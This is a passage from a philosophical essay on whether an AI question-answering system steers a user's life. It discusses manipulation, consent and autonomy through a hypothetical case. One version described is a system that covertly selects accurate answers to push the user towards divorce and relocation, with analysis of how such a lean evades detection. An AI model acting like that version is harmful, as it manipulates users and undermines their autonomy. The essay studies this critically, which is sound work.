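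The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a position between these two groups in *(Online) Manipulation*. He argues that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the chosen method reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. Manipulation then doesn't have to be hidden, but it still requires an aim. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) loosens the requirement of an aim, so that an influence only needs a function, meaning an effect that explains why the influence is there. A website that makes it hard to cancel a subscription has the function of locking customers in, even if nobody intended that.

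Klenk discusses a politician who wins voters over with good arguments only because she thinks they will work best. He thinks she still manipulates the voters, since she would have used anything else that worked. Similarly, Version C's answers may give Ana excellent reasons to move, but it chose them because they would get her to move. Version A doesn't manipulate her, because getting her to move has no part in explaining its answers, though it might also seem indifferent in Klenk's sense, since it doesn't choose answers in order to reveal reasons either. Without the requirement that the effect help explain the influence, the weather would manipulate people too. Klenk acknowledges that it remains a challenge to keep the account from classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

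### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

The four dimensions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* help to show how much of manipulation depends on an aim.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. Version C has one if it acquired its aim from training that rewarded moves. Version B has an incentive to please whoever rates it, and the longer the period each rating covers, the more of a user's life it could change to improve that rating. Version A has no incentive to influence people. But incentives alone don't determine whether a system manipulates anyone, because a system may never learn to exploit an incentive, and one with random settings could manipulate somebody by luck.

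On this account, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, whether or not it has anything like a human mind. Version C plans in this sense every time it compares two rent figures. Version B might have learned to plan for good ratings, or it might only have picked up habits that past users liked, and we can't tell which from the transcript. Version A may work out how Ana would react to a forecast, but it has no objective that her reaction serves. One reason for including intent is that a system trying things at random might once hit on a covert and harmful way to increase its reward, and it would be odd to call that manipulation if the system never did it again.

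Covertness is the degree to which someone is unaware of how a system is attempting to change her. Ana doesn't know how any of the three versions chooses its answers, but version A isn't covert, because it isn't attempting to change her. Covertness also matters more for manipulation than for steering. If version C announced its aim and Ana welcomed it, the result would be persuasion by the paper's definition, but version C would still be steering her, as a mountain guide does.

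Harm can't distinguish the versions, because Ana ends up with the same life in each. It is also hard to measure, since any estimate needs a baseline. Comparing Ana with how she was before she used the oracle would count every change as harm, including changes she would have made anyway. Some researchers have suggested avoiding the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. One objection in the paper is that this would include a system that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn, though such a system would be useless if it didn't influence them.

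### Can identical words differ in whether they steer?

An obvious objection to the aim-based view is that Ana read the same 200 answers in every version, had the same thoughts about them, and made the same decisions. If version A's answers didn't steer her, how could the same words have steered her when version C produced them?

*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) gives a reason to think they could. In Shakespeare's play, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. Suppose that, unknown to Iago, she really had been. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how he came to hold it. If he had got the same belief from a bad dream, that would be tragic but not manipulation. So whether a belief results from manipulation depends on where it came from, and we can't tell by inspecting the belief alone.

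In Klenk's own account, an injustice must explain the manipulated belief or behaviour, and he argues that technology can play a part in this without having any intentions. His claim is about manipulation, not steering in general, but steering seems to depend on history in the same way. The bus and the tram suggest this, because they follow identical routes but differ in what would have happened if the driver had wanted to go elsewhere.

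The objection is right, though, that if version C gave Ana exactly the answers version A would have given her, its aim made no difference to her life. A driver on a perfectly straight road is still steering, because she would correct the bus if it drifted, but her passengers would have arrived just the same if she had let go of the wheel. Someone who cares only about what happened to Ana can reasonably say that the aim didn't matter. In practice it would almost always matter, because the two versions would almost certainly give different answers at some point over 200 questions.

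### What a lean looks like over 200 answers

Suppose each of Ana's 200 questions has two accurate answers, worded differently. One wording shifts her one unit towards moving and the other shifts her one unit away. If the system chooses without regard to direction, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the average total is zero. The standard deviation across runs is √200, or about 14 units, and roughly seven runs in ten end within 14 units of zero.

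If the system favours the move with probability *p*, the average total after *n* answers is

*n* × (2*p* − 1).

Favouring the move 60% of the time therefore gives 40 on average, and always favouring it gives 200. No single answer would look suspicious in either case, since both wordings are accurate. A lean becomes visible because it grows in proportion to the number of answers, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number:

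| Number of answers | Average total with a 60% lean | Standard deviation with no lean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 10 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 40 | 14.1 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 31.6 | 6.3 |

After ten answers, a 60% lean can't be distinguished from chance. After 200, a system with no lean would reach a total of 40 or more in about three runs in a thousand, and would favour the move all 200 times in less than one run in 10⁶⁰.

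Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about intention in general. They concede that intention is hard to be sure of, but say it has a "statistically recognizable behavioral signature": it reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour almost never would. They compare such an outcome to a needle in a haystack, which can be found reliably only with some signal about whether the search is getting closer. Their training method is meant to withhold any such signal.

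The argument concerns serious harms that would take many coordinated errors. Ana's new life isn't that improbable. Plenty of tired nurses retrain, move or divorce without any help from an AI system, so her doing all three is weak evidence of an aim. Any distinctive sign of an aim would have to be in the choice of wordings.

If a million people each had 200 such answers from a system with no lean, nearly 3,000 of them would get a total of 40 or more by chance. If the wordings do affect what people do, those people will be more likely than others to move. An investigator who looks only at users whose lives have changed will then tend to find answers that leaned towards the change, even if the system had no lean. To avoid this, she would have to pick users without knowing how their lives turned out.

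The calculation also makes a lean look easier to detect than it would be. Many of Ana's questions, like the one about the nurses' pay scale, leave little or no latitude in how to answer. If only 60 of the 200 allowed two wordings, a 60% lean would add up to 12 on average, against a standard deviation of nearly 8. The shifts would also vary in size. A competent version C could answer neutrally almost all the time and lean only when answering the three or four questions that mattered most to Ana, which no simple count would reveal.

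The developer can spot a lean much more easily than Ana can, because it can pool answers from many users. With about 22,500 answers, even a 51% share favouring one side would be three standard deviations above the 50% expected by chance. But pooling works only if the system pushes everyone the same way. If it nudges one user towards leaving and another towards staying, the two leans cancel out.

### A lean that nobody aimed

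A 60% lean can arise without an aim. Suppose version A learned about career changes mostly from what people post online. Nurses who retrained and loved it write long accounts of their new lives, while those who stayed and were fairly content write nothing. Colleges add their own publicity. Version A might favour the encouraging wording 60% of the time because most of its evidence is encouraging. Its total would average 40, the same as that of a system weakly aimed at getting Ana to move, so we could never tell the two apart by counting wordings.

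This is a gap in the case for disinterested systems. Training that never rewards a system for what its answers cause, a property called consequence invariance, doesn't remove a slant already in the data. Bengio and colleagues list neutral data and neutral starting assumptions among the conditions of their safety argument. They also note that someone might engineer either one so that even a perfectly honest system led towards harm. Ana's case could arise without any such intent, if contented people write less than converts do.

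Changing Ana's situation can reveal differences between the versions that counting their wordings can't. Once she has signed a lease and can't back out, leaning can no longer affect what she does, so version C should stop. The slanted version A will go on favouring the encouraging wording 60% of the time. If encouragement starts to put Ana off, version C will switch to discouraging wordings, but version A won't. Neither test would identify version B, which no longer adapts. To tell its lean from a slant in the data, someone would have to retrain it with different ratings and see whether the lean changed.

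The effect-based definitions are most attractive when we ask whether the slanted version A steered Ana. Version A pushed her 40 units towards the move, and if she would resent that push from version C, it may seem arbitrary not to resent it from version A.

However, if Ana learns that version A is too encouraging about career changes, she can discount what it says, and it won't find another way to encourage her. Version C will, because it adjusts its answers to whatever she does. This practical difference seems a good enough reason to reserve "steering" for influence that has an aim behind it, and to say that the slanted version A misdirected her. Misdirection can be just as bad for her, and may well be if she never finds out about the slant.

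### Do the developers steer?

A system with no aim of its own can still be used to steer people. If version A's developers deliberately filled its training data with stories of happy movers to get people to move, then they used version A to steer Ana.

If the developers had no idea about the slant, it is much harder to say that they steered anyone, even if they profited from it. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and luck*, discuss the suggestion that people who get what they want without trying have luck and not power. A developer whose company happens to earn more when nurses retrain would be lucky in this sense, but could still be to blame for not checking for the slant. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* states that designers remain responsible for making their systems safe, whatever we say about the systems' intentions.

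The difficult case is a developer that discovers the slant and leaves it in. The developer might say the slant is a side effect of using the best data available, and that it never intended anybody to move. Ward and colleagues distinguish direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome, from indirect intent, which also covers the almost certain side effects of what the agent wants. The developer admits to indirect intent at most.

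We can test that defence by asking what the developer would have done about a slant in the other direction. Suppose it would have quickly fixed a version A that discouraged people from retraining, but left the one that encouraged them alone because it was good for business. Then the direction of the slant explains why it is still there, and the developer is steering its users by choosing which errors to correct. If it would have left either slant in place because fixing data is expensive, it is careless but isn't steering anyone.

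The same thing can happen without anybody deciding to keep the slant. A company might test several versions each year and release the one that keeps the most subscribers. If people who change their lives have more questions, and so stay subscribed longer, the versions that encourage change will tend to be chosen. Everyone involved could honestly deny having wanted Ana to move, but her move would still be part of why the system answers as it does. On Klenk's functional account, that is enough for the influence to count as purposeful. A company that wanted to rule this out would have to check for slants both toward and against change before choosing a version, and its records of which slants it corrected would be far better evidence than Ana's transcript.

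## Does agreeing to each answer mean agreeing to the whole change?

Ana chose all 200 questions, and the oracle never contacted her. She could have stopped on any evening, and she enrolled, packed and filed for divorce herself. On the consent-based view, these facts matter most. She received only the answers she asked for, and she alone decided what to do about them, so it is hard to see how anyone else could have been directing her life.

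Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this argument in *Leviathan*. He distinguished command, where the only reason to obey is that the speaker wants it, from counsel, where the reasons come from the listener's own good. Counsel never obliges anyone, because the person who ignores it bears the loss. Hobbes added that whoever asks for counsel is its author. By asking, she permits the adviser to say what he thinks best, so she can't fairly accuse him afterwards, as long as he kept to the question. John Stuart Mill similarly argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that other people may offer a person considerations to help her judge, but she remains the final judge of her own affairs.

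Ana's oracle looks even more innocent than Hobbes's adviser, since it never tells her to do anything. But Hobbes's first condition for good counsel is that the adviser's interests must not conflict with those of the person he advises. An adviser who presses his advice for his own ends is corrupt even if the advice is good, in the same way that a judge who takes payment for a just sentence is not a just judge. That seems to count against version C, even when its answers match version A's word for word. Version A is closer to Hobbes's account of learning from the senses, in which objects work on people "without passion or interest of their own".

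Hobbes thought that pressing people works mainly on crowds, because a single listener can interrupt and examine the reasons. Ana could examine the reasons as often as she liked, but with version C she would only have found that every answer was accurate.

Hobbes was also thinking mostly of rulers, who ask for advice about a decision they already face. Ana asked for all 200 answers, so in Hobbes's sense she is their author. But she never asked whether she should have a different life, so it doesn't yet follow that she authored their combined effect.

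### What each agreement covers

Consent can change what an act is, turning "a trespass into a dinner party", as the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd wrote (quoted in Solove, 2024, *Murky Consent*). But it does this only within its scope, meaning the acts, purposes and extent that the person agreed to. A woman who invites her neighbour to dinner on Friday hasn't agreed to a visit on Saturday, or to his reading her letters while she cooks.

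Suppose she does invite him for Saturday, and then for nearly every night over the next eight months. Her children start to treat him as a stepfather. He has never come without an invitation, yet she can truthfully say that she never agreed to him taking on that role. But someone who buys a brick a day for 200 days can hardly deny having agreed to own 200 bricks, because the pile is nothing more than the bricks. Ana's answers seem more like the dinners, which together gave him a place in the family.

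A defender of the oracle can reasonably reply that nobody needs to consent to her own actions. Ana herself moved and divorced, and the oracle only answered the questions she asked. This reply would be conclusive if steering always meant doing something to a person that she hadn't requested.

However, consent can also be limited to certain purposes. An invitation to dinner doesn't cover a guest who comes to work out how to burgle the house, even if he behaves like any other guest. Ana asked for answers to her questions, but there is no sign that she agreed to let anyone choose those answers for their power to get her to move. The consent-based view can therefore treat versions A and C differently, even though their transcripts are identical. In version B, whether she consented depends on what the developer told her. If she knew that past users' ratings had shaped the answers, and how that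 tends to affect them, she accepted it by continuing.

Ana's consent also covers only Ana. Her husband asked no questions, and his life changed as well.

Besides, consent normally means that someone wasn't wronged, but she may still have been steered, as walkers are by a mountain guide they hired. Ana's consent could show that the oracle didn't steer her only if it showed that the direction was her own, and for that she would have to have consented to the whole change.

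### A series of steps each worth taking

Philosophers have used a thought experiment to study how sensible steps can lead somewhere terrible. In Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994), a man agrees to carry a device that passes electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week, he may try out different settings before the dial returns to where it was. He then either stays at that setting or moves up by one and receives $10,000. He can never permanently return to a lower setting.

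He can't feel any difference between one setting and the next. In the first week, setting 1 feels just like setting 0 and pays $10,000, so he advances. The same is true of each new setting every week after that. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that his preferences form a loop. He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. He knows what the high settings are like because he can feel them for himself. So a person can have all the relevant information at each step, agree to each step for a good reason, and still end up worse off, by his own preferences, than when he started. This defeats the simplest consent-based defence, that the whole must be acceptable to Ana because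 every part was.

Quinn's example is about whether the man is rational, which is a separate question from whether he consented. If he complained at setting 1,000, the doctors could reply that he had understood the terms and knew every week what the higher settings were like. He may well have consented to something foolish. Ana could not see that divorce lay ahead, and she had no chance to try out the new life first. In this respect, her consent to the whole change is weaker than his.

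The example fits Ana badly in other respects. She wouldn't pay to go back. Some of her steps, such as signing a lease, were large enough for anyone to notice. And the loop works only if the man's preferences stay the same, while Ana's changed along the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets aside people who have changed so much that they have no lasting concerns, since their choices may be bound to conflict over time. Ana probably hasn't changed that much, but her approval of the new life may come from preferences she didn't have at the start.

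The difficulty of finding the step where she should have stopped does carry over. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that people often face choices that do negligible harm each time but serious harm when repeated. Quinn had a bleaker case in mind than overeating or smoking. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes him on the possible connection "between pleasurable moments of idleness and wasted lives".

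### Where should someone in this position stop?

Quinn advised the self-torturer to choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But when he gets there, one more step still looks better. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore accepts that each advance would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but argues that he still sometimes ought not to advance.

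Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe an argument by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy that neighbouring settings are not really the same for the self-torturer. Suppose he repeatedly describes how each setting feels. He might say "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% at the next. That difference is evidence of slightly more pain, so he should count it, and at some point the extra money will no longer be worth the extra pain.

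Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this doesn't help a smoker if each cigarette carries its own small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. The next cigarette is then exactly as good a bargain as the last one was. Ana's questions might be similar. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of setting off some major change in her life, which she would happily risk to find out what a flat costs. The chance that at least one of 200 answers does so is

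1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

She accepted a 1% risk 200 times and ended up with a total risk of about 87%, though no question was riskier than the one before. This figure assumes the questions were independent, and hers weren't, because many grew out of earlier answers. But the example shows how much larger the total risk can be than the risk of each answer.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution to the puzzle applies ordinary reasoning about means and ends to what they call vague projects, which have no definite moment of completion. Keeping a marriage going is an example. If each question took up an evening that Ana would otherwise have spent with her husband, the 200 questions filled about four evenings in every five. No single evening ended the marriage. If she wanted it to last, she had a good reason not to spend nearly all her evenings this way, but that reason didn't apply to any particular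 evening or question. An answer to the question in front of her couldn't have given her that reason.

### When someone else picks the comparisons

An answerer with an aim can also use loops in a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an everyday example, adapted here to Ana. Her job on the ward is fascinating and badly paid, a clinic job is fairly interesting and pays reasonably, and an office job is dull and pays very well. She prefers the ward to the clinic, and the clinic to the office, because in each case the extra pay is too small to make up for duller work. But she prefers the office to the ward, because the office pays much more.

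If someone offers her the clinic job while she works on the ward, she turns it down. A system whose goal is to move her to the clinic should therefore start by telling her, accurately, how the office compares with the ward. She moves to the office. Then it tells her how the clinic compares with the office, and she moves again. She made both moves freely and on accurate information, and she now has the job she would have refused on the first day.

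Whoever picks the comparisons can lead her to any of the three jobs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research suggests that preferences that form a loop, like hers, exist and may be quite common. An honest oracle can't offer comparisons she hasn't requested, which limits version C a good deal. But if she asks what else she could do, it has to compare the alternatives with something, and her agreement to each move won't show that she chose the route. She can protect herself by asking for all three jobs side by side, which won't remove the loop but will let her see it.

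### Changing a life without deciding to

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes three ways people's lives change direction. Someone who opts faces a choice that she knows will transform her and that she can't take back. A convert knows her life is about to change but doesn't feel she has a choice. A drifter knows she is making decisions but doesn't see that any of them is big. She can see only in retrospect that together they settled what her life would be. Ullmann-Margalit returned to these distinctions in *Big Decisions* (2006).

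She quotes the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who observed that a gradual increase in commitment can lock someone into a career or a marriage without any definite decision. It seems just as possible to drift out of either one. Ana asks about burnout because she is tired, about pay because she has been thinking about work, and about rents because she wonders what a colleague's flat costs. In the third month, she might have been astonished to be asked whether she was leaving her husband.

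However, Ana can't have drifted all the way. She had to enrol in college, sign a lease and go through a court to divorce, and each time she knew she was making a big decision. She did drift into facing these decisions, and by then the earlier steps had changed what she would lose by saying no.

The same is true of Ana's freedom to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the biblical Abraham, who sets out to sacrifice his son. He might still turn back at the foot of the mountain, but that would be worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged the trust between them. Ana could close the program at any time, but once she had told her husband she was thinking of leaving, she could no longer stay in the marriage as it was before she told him.

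Small steps can also be a sensible way of making a big decision. Ullmann-Margalit recommends them where possible: a couple might live together before marrying, or an academic might teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* calls this testing the waters, and also mentions arranging housing before emigrating as a way to limit the risk. Someone testing the waters would ask exactly what Ana asked about rents. The transcript alone may not show whether she was drifting or testing a plan. The important question is whether she knew the small steps were part of a big decision, which on the consent-based view makes a large difference to what she agreed to.

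Ullmann-Margalit suggests that a drifter sometimes deceives herself about facing a big decision that an informed spectator could see. Anyone who read Ana's questions in order might have seen such a decision by the time she asked about separation law. The oracle had all her questions too, but an honest oracle never raises a topic, so it couldn't have told her unless she asked.

### Why separate permissions are hard to add up

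Privacy scholars have asked what the small permissions people constantly give online add up to. Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) argues that many privacy harms arise when different organisations combine pieces of information over time. People can't weigh the costs of revealing one piece without knowing what others will later do with it. Solove concludes that it makes more sense to assess the costs and benefits cumulatively than one transaction at a time.

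In his later article, Solove describes a shopper who lets an online shop track her in exchange for a 10% discount. The discount is immediate, but to estimate the possible harm from being tracked, she would need to know how the shop's algorithm works and what other data goes into it. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years, and he says his own decisions about it are wild guesses.

Ana was in a similar position each time she typed a question. She got something useful straight away, and any effect on her marriage was distant and uncertain. But the comparison is only partly fair, because companies combine people's data out of sight, whereas Ana's answers came together in her own head, where she could think about them. She could also reread the transcript, which no shopper can do with her data. Solove thinks privacy decisions are close to impossible, but Ana only found it difficult to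 see where the answers were leading.

His argument applies better to Ana's questions than to the answers. Someone who asks about burnout, then rents, then the law on shared houses reveals a lot, perhaps more than she has admitted to herself. Version A can use this to understand what she means, while Version C can use it to work out which fact would affect her most, and when. Ana might have been comfortable revealing each of these things and still have objected to what they revealed together.

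Asking for permission more often may not solve the problem. European guidance on data protection says that consent for several purposes needs a separate opt-in for each, but it also acknowledges that people who get too many requests stop reading them. Ana would likewise stop reading a box that asked, before each of 200 answers, whether she accepted that answer's influence on her life.

Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky". Such consent would give a company a weak licence to use people's data, subject to duties such as loyalty to them and respect for their reasonable expectations. His proposal concerns only privacy, but the idea seems right for Ana too. Her requests permitted the oracle to answer her, but little more. The duty of loyalty resembles Hobbes's demand that an adviser's interests not conflict with those of the person asking for advice.

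### What her approval is worth now

Suppose Ana is happy in her new life. If someone told her she had never agreed to the change as a whole, she might say she agrees to it now. But the answers helped make her someone who approves of it.

*Big Decisions* includes a story about a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. He now approved of having preferences that his old self hadn't wanted to have. Ullmann-Margalit asks which self's judgment should settle whether he chose rightly. A post on OUPblog raises the same question about people considering adoption, along with the question of whether they should compromise between their current values and those they may have later.

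A strong argument against letting the later self decide whether there was consent is that any influence able to produce approval would then be permissible, including a sect that turned every recruit into a grateful member. The more thoroughly an influence changed someone, the less likely they would be to object to it.

Ana's approval afterward may also be weak evidence of what she would have accepted beforehand. Suppose 90% of people in her position approve of their lives after a move like hers, and 90% also approve if they stay put. Then she would be equally likely to approve whether the answers led her to move or to stay. We can infer from her approval that she has adapted to her life, which is good, but not that she would have chosen it.

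The obvious reply is that all education works this way. A child can't agree in advance to become a lover of books on the basis of tastes she will only get from reading. Ana's nursing training presumably taught her to care about things she had barely noticed before, and nobody thinks her pride in her work is worthless because of it. If approval doesn't count when the thing approved of helped produce it, people can hardly approve of anything important about themselves.

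This reply shows that the argument can't be used to dismiss her approval altogether. But we don't usually judge education by its graduates' gratitude alone. Parents can look at what a school teaches, pupils know they are in a classroom, and good teaching makes them better at criticising their teachers. Many pupils end up rejecting what they learned. Approval seems worth more when it comes from a process that could easily have produced disapproval.

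Version A does reasonably well by this standard. If Ana had asked how many people regret such a move, it would have reported what the evidence showed, regardless of how that affected her enthusiasm. Version C would have looked for the most encouraging accurate figure. Version B could be the worst of the three. If its training used ratings that people gave months later, that training selected for approval itself, so we should expect Ana to approve even if the answers served her badly. Users have given higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

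Ana can still drop a complaint by approving later, though this doesn't mean she gave permission beforehand. If a friend borrows her car without asking, for example, she can tell him afterwards that she doesn't mind. Similarly, she could decide not to hold the oracle's influence against its developer. But she can only forgive what she knows about, so if she believes she used version A, she hasn't forgiven anyone for version C.

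### What consent to the whole change would require

Ana's consent could cover the whole change even if she didn't foresee every detail, just as patients agree to operations without knowing where each stitch will go. But she would need to have seen the overall direction, which means recognizing that her questions were mostly about leaving and that people who ask such questions quite often leave.

She would also need a real chance to review that direction while turning back was still fairly easy. The best times are probably just before steps that are hard to undo, such as giving notice at the hospital or signing the lease. Four reviews in eight months would be much less tiring than 200 requests for permission. Since an honest oracle can't start a review, Ana would have to arrange it herself, perhaps by asking at the beginning for a monthly summary of what her questions had been about.

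A summary is another answer, though, and it leaves as much choice about what to emphasize as any other. "You have mostly asked about your career" and "you have mostly asked about living alone" might both be accurate, and the second could even turn a vague unhappiness into a plan. A friend who read the transcript would give her an independent view of it.

Finally, Ana would need to know how the system chooses its answers. She doesn't need to understand the algorithm in detail, which, as Solove says, most people can't do. She needs to know whether the effect an answer would have on her influences whether she gets it, and if so, which effect the system favours. She can't check this herself, so somebody with access to the system and its training would have to. If she learned that version C favoured the move and carried on anyway, it would be steering her with her consent, like a career coach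 she had hired to push her.

Few real users would meet all these conditions, and Ana may not have met any of them. If she met none, she didn't consent to the whole change, even if she was using version A, but version A may still not have steered her. A chance meeting or a hospital closure can also change people's lives without their consent and without anyone directing them. Lack of consent removes one defence against the charge of steering, but whoever makes the charge still has to show that something other than Ana set the direction of the change.

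## Does the user still govern her own life?

Many people use their own judgment throughout and still end up somewhere they never planned. Ana could be one of them, even if she never consented to the change as a whole. On the autonomy-based view, what matters is whether the values and reasoning behind the move were hers. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this. Some concern only her current state of mind, while others concern how she came to have it or whom she depends on.

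### Being moved by a desire she accepts

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug, want not to act on the craving, and take the drug anyway. Frankfurt contrasts him with a willing addict, who craves the drug just as badly but is content to act on the craving.

Ana wants to leave her husband. If she is content to let that desire decide what she does, she passes Frankfurt's test. If she wishes she could stop imagining life without him but files for divorce anyway, she fails. The test gives the same result for versions A, B and C, because the same 200 answers led to the same thoughts and therefore the same desires, including her desires about her desires.

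Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. He later wrote that it is irrelevant how a person came to identify with the desires she acts on. The usual objection is that a skilled manipulator could give someone both a desire and contentment with it. If Ana asked how people feel after leaving, version C could choose true accounts by people who were proud of having wanted to go. This seems a serious problem for any test of self-government that ignores how a person's desires arose. But Frankfurt's test does detect something the others may miss. If Ana is fighting her own wish to leave, something is wrong, and inspecting the oracle would not reveal it.

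### What she would feel if she knew

In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends partly on its history. Roughly, a desire is Ana's own if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after thinking carefully about how she came to have it. Alienation is stronger than regret, since it means experiencing the desire as foreign and wanting to disown it. Ana also has to be able to reflect critically, so her verdict doesn't count if the influence in question has damaged that ability.

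Suppose someone tells Ana exactly how her system worked. If it was version A, she might be annoyed about gaps in the evidence, but she would have little to disown. If it was version B, she learns that strangers' ratings influenced what she read about burnout. Some people would find that disturbing, while others would say that newspapers also print what readers like. If it was version C, she learns that a program picked each answer because it was likely to get her to leave, and she might start to distrust every wish she formed in those eight months.

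So Christman's account can distinguish the versions only by Ana's reaction. Another woman with the same history might approve of what version C did, and on this account her desires would still be her own.

If Ana also heard that version A would have given her the same 200 answers, she might reasonably stop feeling alienated. With real systems, some of the answers would probably have been different. If eleven would have been, and she signed the lease because of two of them, she would have something specific to object to.

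This test differs from asking whether she approves of her new life, because she might love the city and still be appalled by how she came to live there.

### Options and independence

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. Two of his examples show an inadequate range. A man trapped in a pit can choose only trivial things, such as when to eat or which ear to scratch. A woman hunted by a fierce animal on a small island has only momentous choices, because everything she does affects whether she survives.

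Ana's options probably improved. She could always have retrained, but that option was of little use to her until she knew what the course cost and where it could lead. The improvement is the same in all three versions because it comes from the words.

Independence does separate the versions. Raz objects to manipulation because it interferes with how a person forms preferences and makes decisions, even when it leaves her options unchanged. Version C could widen Ana's options by telling her about forty jobs she had never heard of, and still violate her independence if it chose what to say about each one to get her to move. Version A respects her independence. Version B probably does too, because no one involved in its training had any plans for Ana, but that defence would be weaker if the developer knowingly selected for ratings given after people had moved.

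Raz asks only that people be *part* authors, so he doesn't require Ana to have made up her mind without help. This makes his account more plausible than one that would count anything she learned from someone else against her. But to apply it to hard cases, we need to know what counts as manipulation, and theorists disagree about whether manipulation requires an aim.

### The people around her

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that people learn to make decisions, and keep the confidence to make them, through their relationships with others. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected many of these accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Some philosophers treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy. Others, such as Marina Oshana, treat them as part of what autonomy is, so that someone in another person's power isn't autonomous even if she is content.

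In the 1990s, Paul Benson described a case close to Ana's. He adapts the film *Gaslight*, in which a husband deliberately makes his wife doubt her sanity. In Benson's version, the husband is a kind doctor who follows the accepted science of his day, which classes lively, imaginative women as ill. His wife trusts him and stops regarding herself as competent to run her life. Nobody has tried to harm her, but she has lost something that seems necessary for autonomy.

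The doctor is like version A with slanted evidence. If that evidence made ordinary tiredness look like illness, Ana might stop trusting her own sense of how she felt. Under the aim-based view, the system wouldn't have steered her, but she would still be less able to govern her life. Conversely, a career coach she hired could steer her to a new job and leave her more confident in her own judgment. So a loss of autonomy is neither necessary for steering nor proof of it.

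On these accounts, the important facts may not appear in any transcript. Ana might have discussed each answer with her sister, or she might have stopped discussing anything with anyone. She might still be able to choose a flat when the system was down.

### Depending on a source that could tilt her

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) gives the most demanding test. Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination and says that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one at any time.

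The obvious candidate for the master is the program's developer, since the program itself is a poor one. Suppose the developer could replace version A with version C overnight and Ana would see the same screen the next morning. Then even while she uses version A, she depends on the developer's restraint. The two versions still differ, because in version A the developer doesn't use this power, but Pettit counts the existence of the power as a loss in itself. A check on the developer would remove that loss if Ana, or someone acting for her, could rely on it.

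One could object that everybody depends on experts, including mechanics and surgeons, and we don't usually call them our masters. Pettit objects to unchecked power over people, not to every kind of reliance, and he can reply that licensing bodies, courts and second opinions limit what a surgeon can do.

Another objection is that the developer can't interfere with Ana by giving her accurate answers. Pettit does distinguish offering someone sincere reasons from manipulating what she believes or considers. Version C falls between the two, because its reasons are good but were selected for their effect. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model suggests that a sender can have power without misreporting anything.

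The developer's power over Ana also depends on where else she can get answers. Version C says nothing false, but other sources might mention what it left out. Suppose each source has a 60% chance of leaving out how many people regret such a move. Three independent sources will then all omit it about 22% of the time (0.6³). If all three draw on the same enthusiastic posts, so that they either all omit it or all mention it, the chance is still 60%. Asking a second chatbot may therefore help Ana much less than asking a former colleague who moved and came back.

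### What 1.5 million conversations can show

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, comes closest to a large measurement of lost autonomy. Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. She might wrongly believe the land is degraded scrub. She might know it is a forest, but give in to unnoticed pressure to put economic needs above protecting it. Or she might value the forest and ask an AI to write her public comment, which misstates her position.

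Values rarely appear in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for each of these things to happen. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her health. That control creates potential for disempowerment whether or not he misuses it. This resembles what Pettit calls domination, but Pettit would count the potential itself as a harm, while Sharma and colleagues treat it as a sign of possible harm.

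The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. The researchers compared some of these ratings with human judgments, and over 95% were within one level. This offers only limited reassurance, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

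The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common and varied by subject. It appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total.

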